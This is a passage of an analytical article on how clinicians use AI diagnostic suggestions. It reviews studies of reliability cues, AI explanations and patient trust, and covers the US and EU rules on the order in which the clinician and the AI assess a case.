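- a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light for the specific case, averaged from the judgements of three language models from different families

Physicians given the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the same team's earlier trial, errors planted in three of six cases had lowered scores by 14 points. The cues may recover about half of that loss, though the two trials used different physicians and possibly different versions of ChatGPT.

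The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases. If the cues helped only in the three cases with errors, the gain there was about 15 points. But the cues might also have helped physicians accept the sound recommendations, and the average can't separate the two effects. The trial also can't show which cue mattered, because physicians received both or neither.

Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to detect. ChatGPT didn't make these errors itself, so the three rating models weren't especially likely to share them. On a case ChatGPT actually gets wrong, similar models might make the same mistake and give the wrong answer a green light. The clinician could then be worse off than with no cue, since a green light might persuade her to stop checking. The cues also come from AI, so she can over-rely on them just as she can on an AI diagnosis.

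### Explanations

Explaining the AI's suggestion could protect independent judgement by giving the clinician something to check. If the AI recommends a scan for a man with chest pain because he has had a knee operation, the GP can ask him about the operation. But a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, as it did for the medical students Khanna and colleagues studied.

The best recent evidence for explanations comes from radiology. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, and did not correct the model's mistakes.

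| Output | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first, 80% for all five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists shown the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) more accurate than those shown only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors.

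The AI's accuracy may more simply explain part of the gain. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers as well as its explanations. The three gains also rank in the same order as the accuracy of the AI's leading diagnosis. The step-by-step version was right on one more case out of 20 than the plain version. If the two differed only on that case, it could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. To isolate the effect of the explanation, researchers would have to attach different explanations to the same diagnosis.

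Xu and colleagues came closer to doing this in dermatology. They gave every participant a diagnosis from the same kind of image model. Some saw only the diagnosis and the AI's confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the important areas, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. Besides the physicians, they tested 623 members of the public, who had to tell melanoma from a harmless mole.

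Written explanations made the public follow the AI more closely. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 points with a written explanation and 8.6 without one. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with an explanation and 14.6 without one. An explanation therefore added 4.8 points to the gain and 6.5 points to the loss. On those figures, adding explanations would raise overall accuracy unless the AI was wrong more than about 42% of the time, but it would do so by making people defer to the AI more.

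The physicians' accuracy rose least, by 17.7 points, when the AI gave written explanations. It rose by 25.8 points when they saw only its diagnosis and confidence, though the difference could be due to chance. Written explanations did make the physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely.

Xu and colleagues also describe the physicians as resilient because wrong AI answers barely lowered their accuracy. This is weak evidence of resilience, because only 11.5% of the physicians' unaided leading diagnoses were right, so they had very few right answers to lose. Experience may well protect physicians from bad explanations, but a task this difficult can't show it.

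Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations on an easier task, in which clinicians without AI were 73.0% accurate. With the deliberately biased model, accuracy was 61.7% when clinicians saw only its predictions and 63.9% when they also saw image-based explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. According to AuntMinnie, regulators had called for explanations partly to reduce such errors.

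A highlighted area may be a poor explanation because it shows the clinician where the AI looked but not why that area matters. RSNA's *AI influences diagnostic decisions* describes a study that compared such "local" explanations with "global" ones, which show similar images from earlier cases. When the AI was right, physicians were 92.8% accurate with local explanations and 85.3% accurate with global ones. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 23.6% and 26.1%, respectively. Local explanations therefore made correct advice more useful but did not help physicians reject incorrect advice.

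Step-by-step explanations may work better for radiologists because they can compare each claim with the scan. Spitzer's results are consistent with this but don't establish it. Until a study separates the effect of the explanation's quality from that of the answer's accuracy, hospitals have little reason to use explanations in place of an independent first reading.

### What patients think of the order

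Patients may care whether the clinician makes a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion, even if the order makes no difference to accuracy. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026), members of the German public imagined themselves as patients in four eye consultations. The AI highlighted features on images of the retina and, in some versions, also suggested a diagnosis to the physician.

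In the first experiment, 489 participants trusted the physician's decisions less when the AI had suggested a diagnosis. Many wrote that they feared physicians would rely on the AI too much, and some proposed that the physician record a diagnosis first. The second experiment tested this idea with 570 other people.

| What the physician used | Trust in the decision (1–7) | Willingness to follow the advice (1–7) |
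|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| Highlighting, seen with the images | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Highlighting, seen after her own assessment | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen with the images | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen after her own assessment | 5.35 | 5.67 |

When the physician assessed the images before using diagnostic AI, participants' trust in her decision was no longer significantly lower than with highlighting alone. The effect of this order on their willingness to follow her advice was less certain and could be due to chance (P = 0.07). Every version described a worrying result that needed action, which may have made people willing to follow the advice however she had reached it.

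The participants were imagining a consultation and had an average age of 25, so older patients with real eye disease might respond differently. They also knew that the physician had reached her assessment before consulting the AI, because she stated it first. A real patient wouldn't know that the physician had recorded a diagnosis first unless she told them.

Reading a scan before seeing the AI's advice could also affect how people judge a physician after an error. Schaffernak and colleagues cite a study of a hypothetical malpractice case in which a physician had rejected correct AI advice about a CT scan. Laypeople judged her more harshly if she had read the scan only once, after seeing the advice, than if she had first read it alone. Recording a first diagnosis might therefore give a clinician some protection when she disagrees with the software.

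### What the rules require

Schaffernak and colleagues report that there is no established or regulated standard for clinical workflows that use such software. The main American and European rules do not specify whether the clinician or the AI should assess the patient first.

The US Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026. Under US law, some software that advises clinicians doesn't count as a medical device. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them. She doesn't have to reach a diagnosis before seeing a recommendation, so software that shows one alongside the case with a clear explanation could meet this condition. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the exemption.

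Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, which includes understanding a system's limits, remaining aware of automation bias, and disregarding or overriding its output. The article leaves open whether they should assess the case before seeing that output. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

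A product's instructions can require clinicians to finish their own assessment before they see the software's output, as the instructions for early mammography software did. Unless the software locks its output until then, this order depends on clinicians following the instructions.
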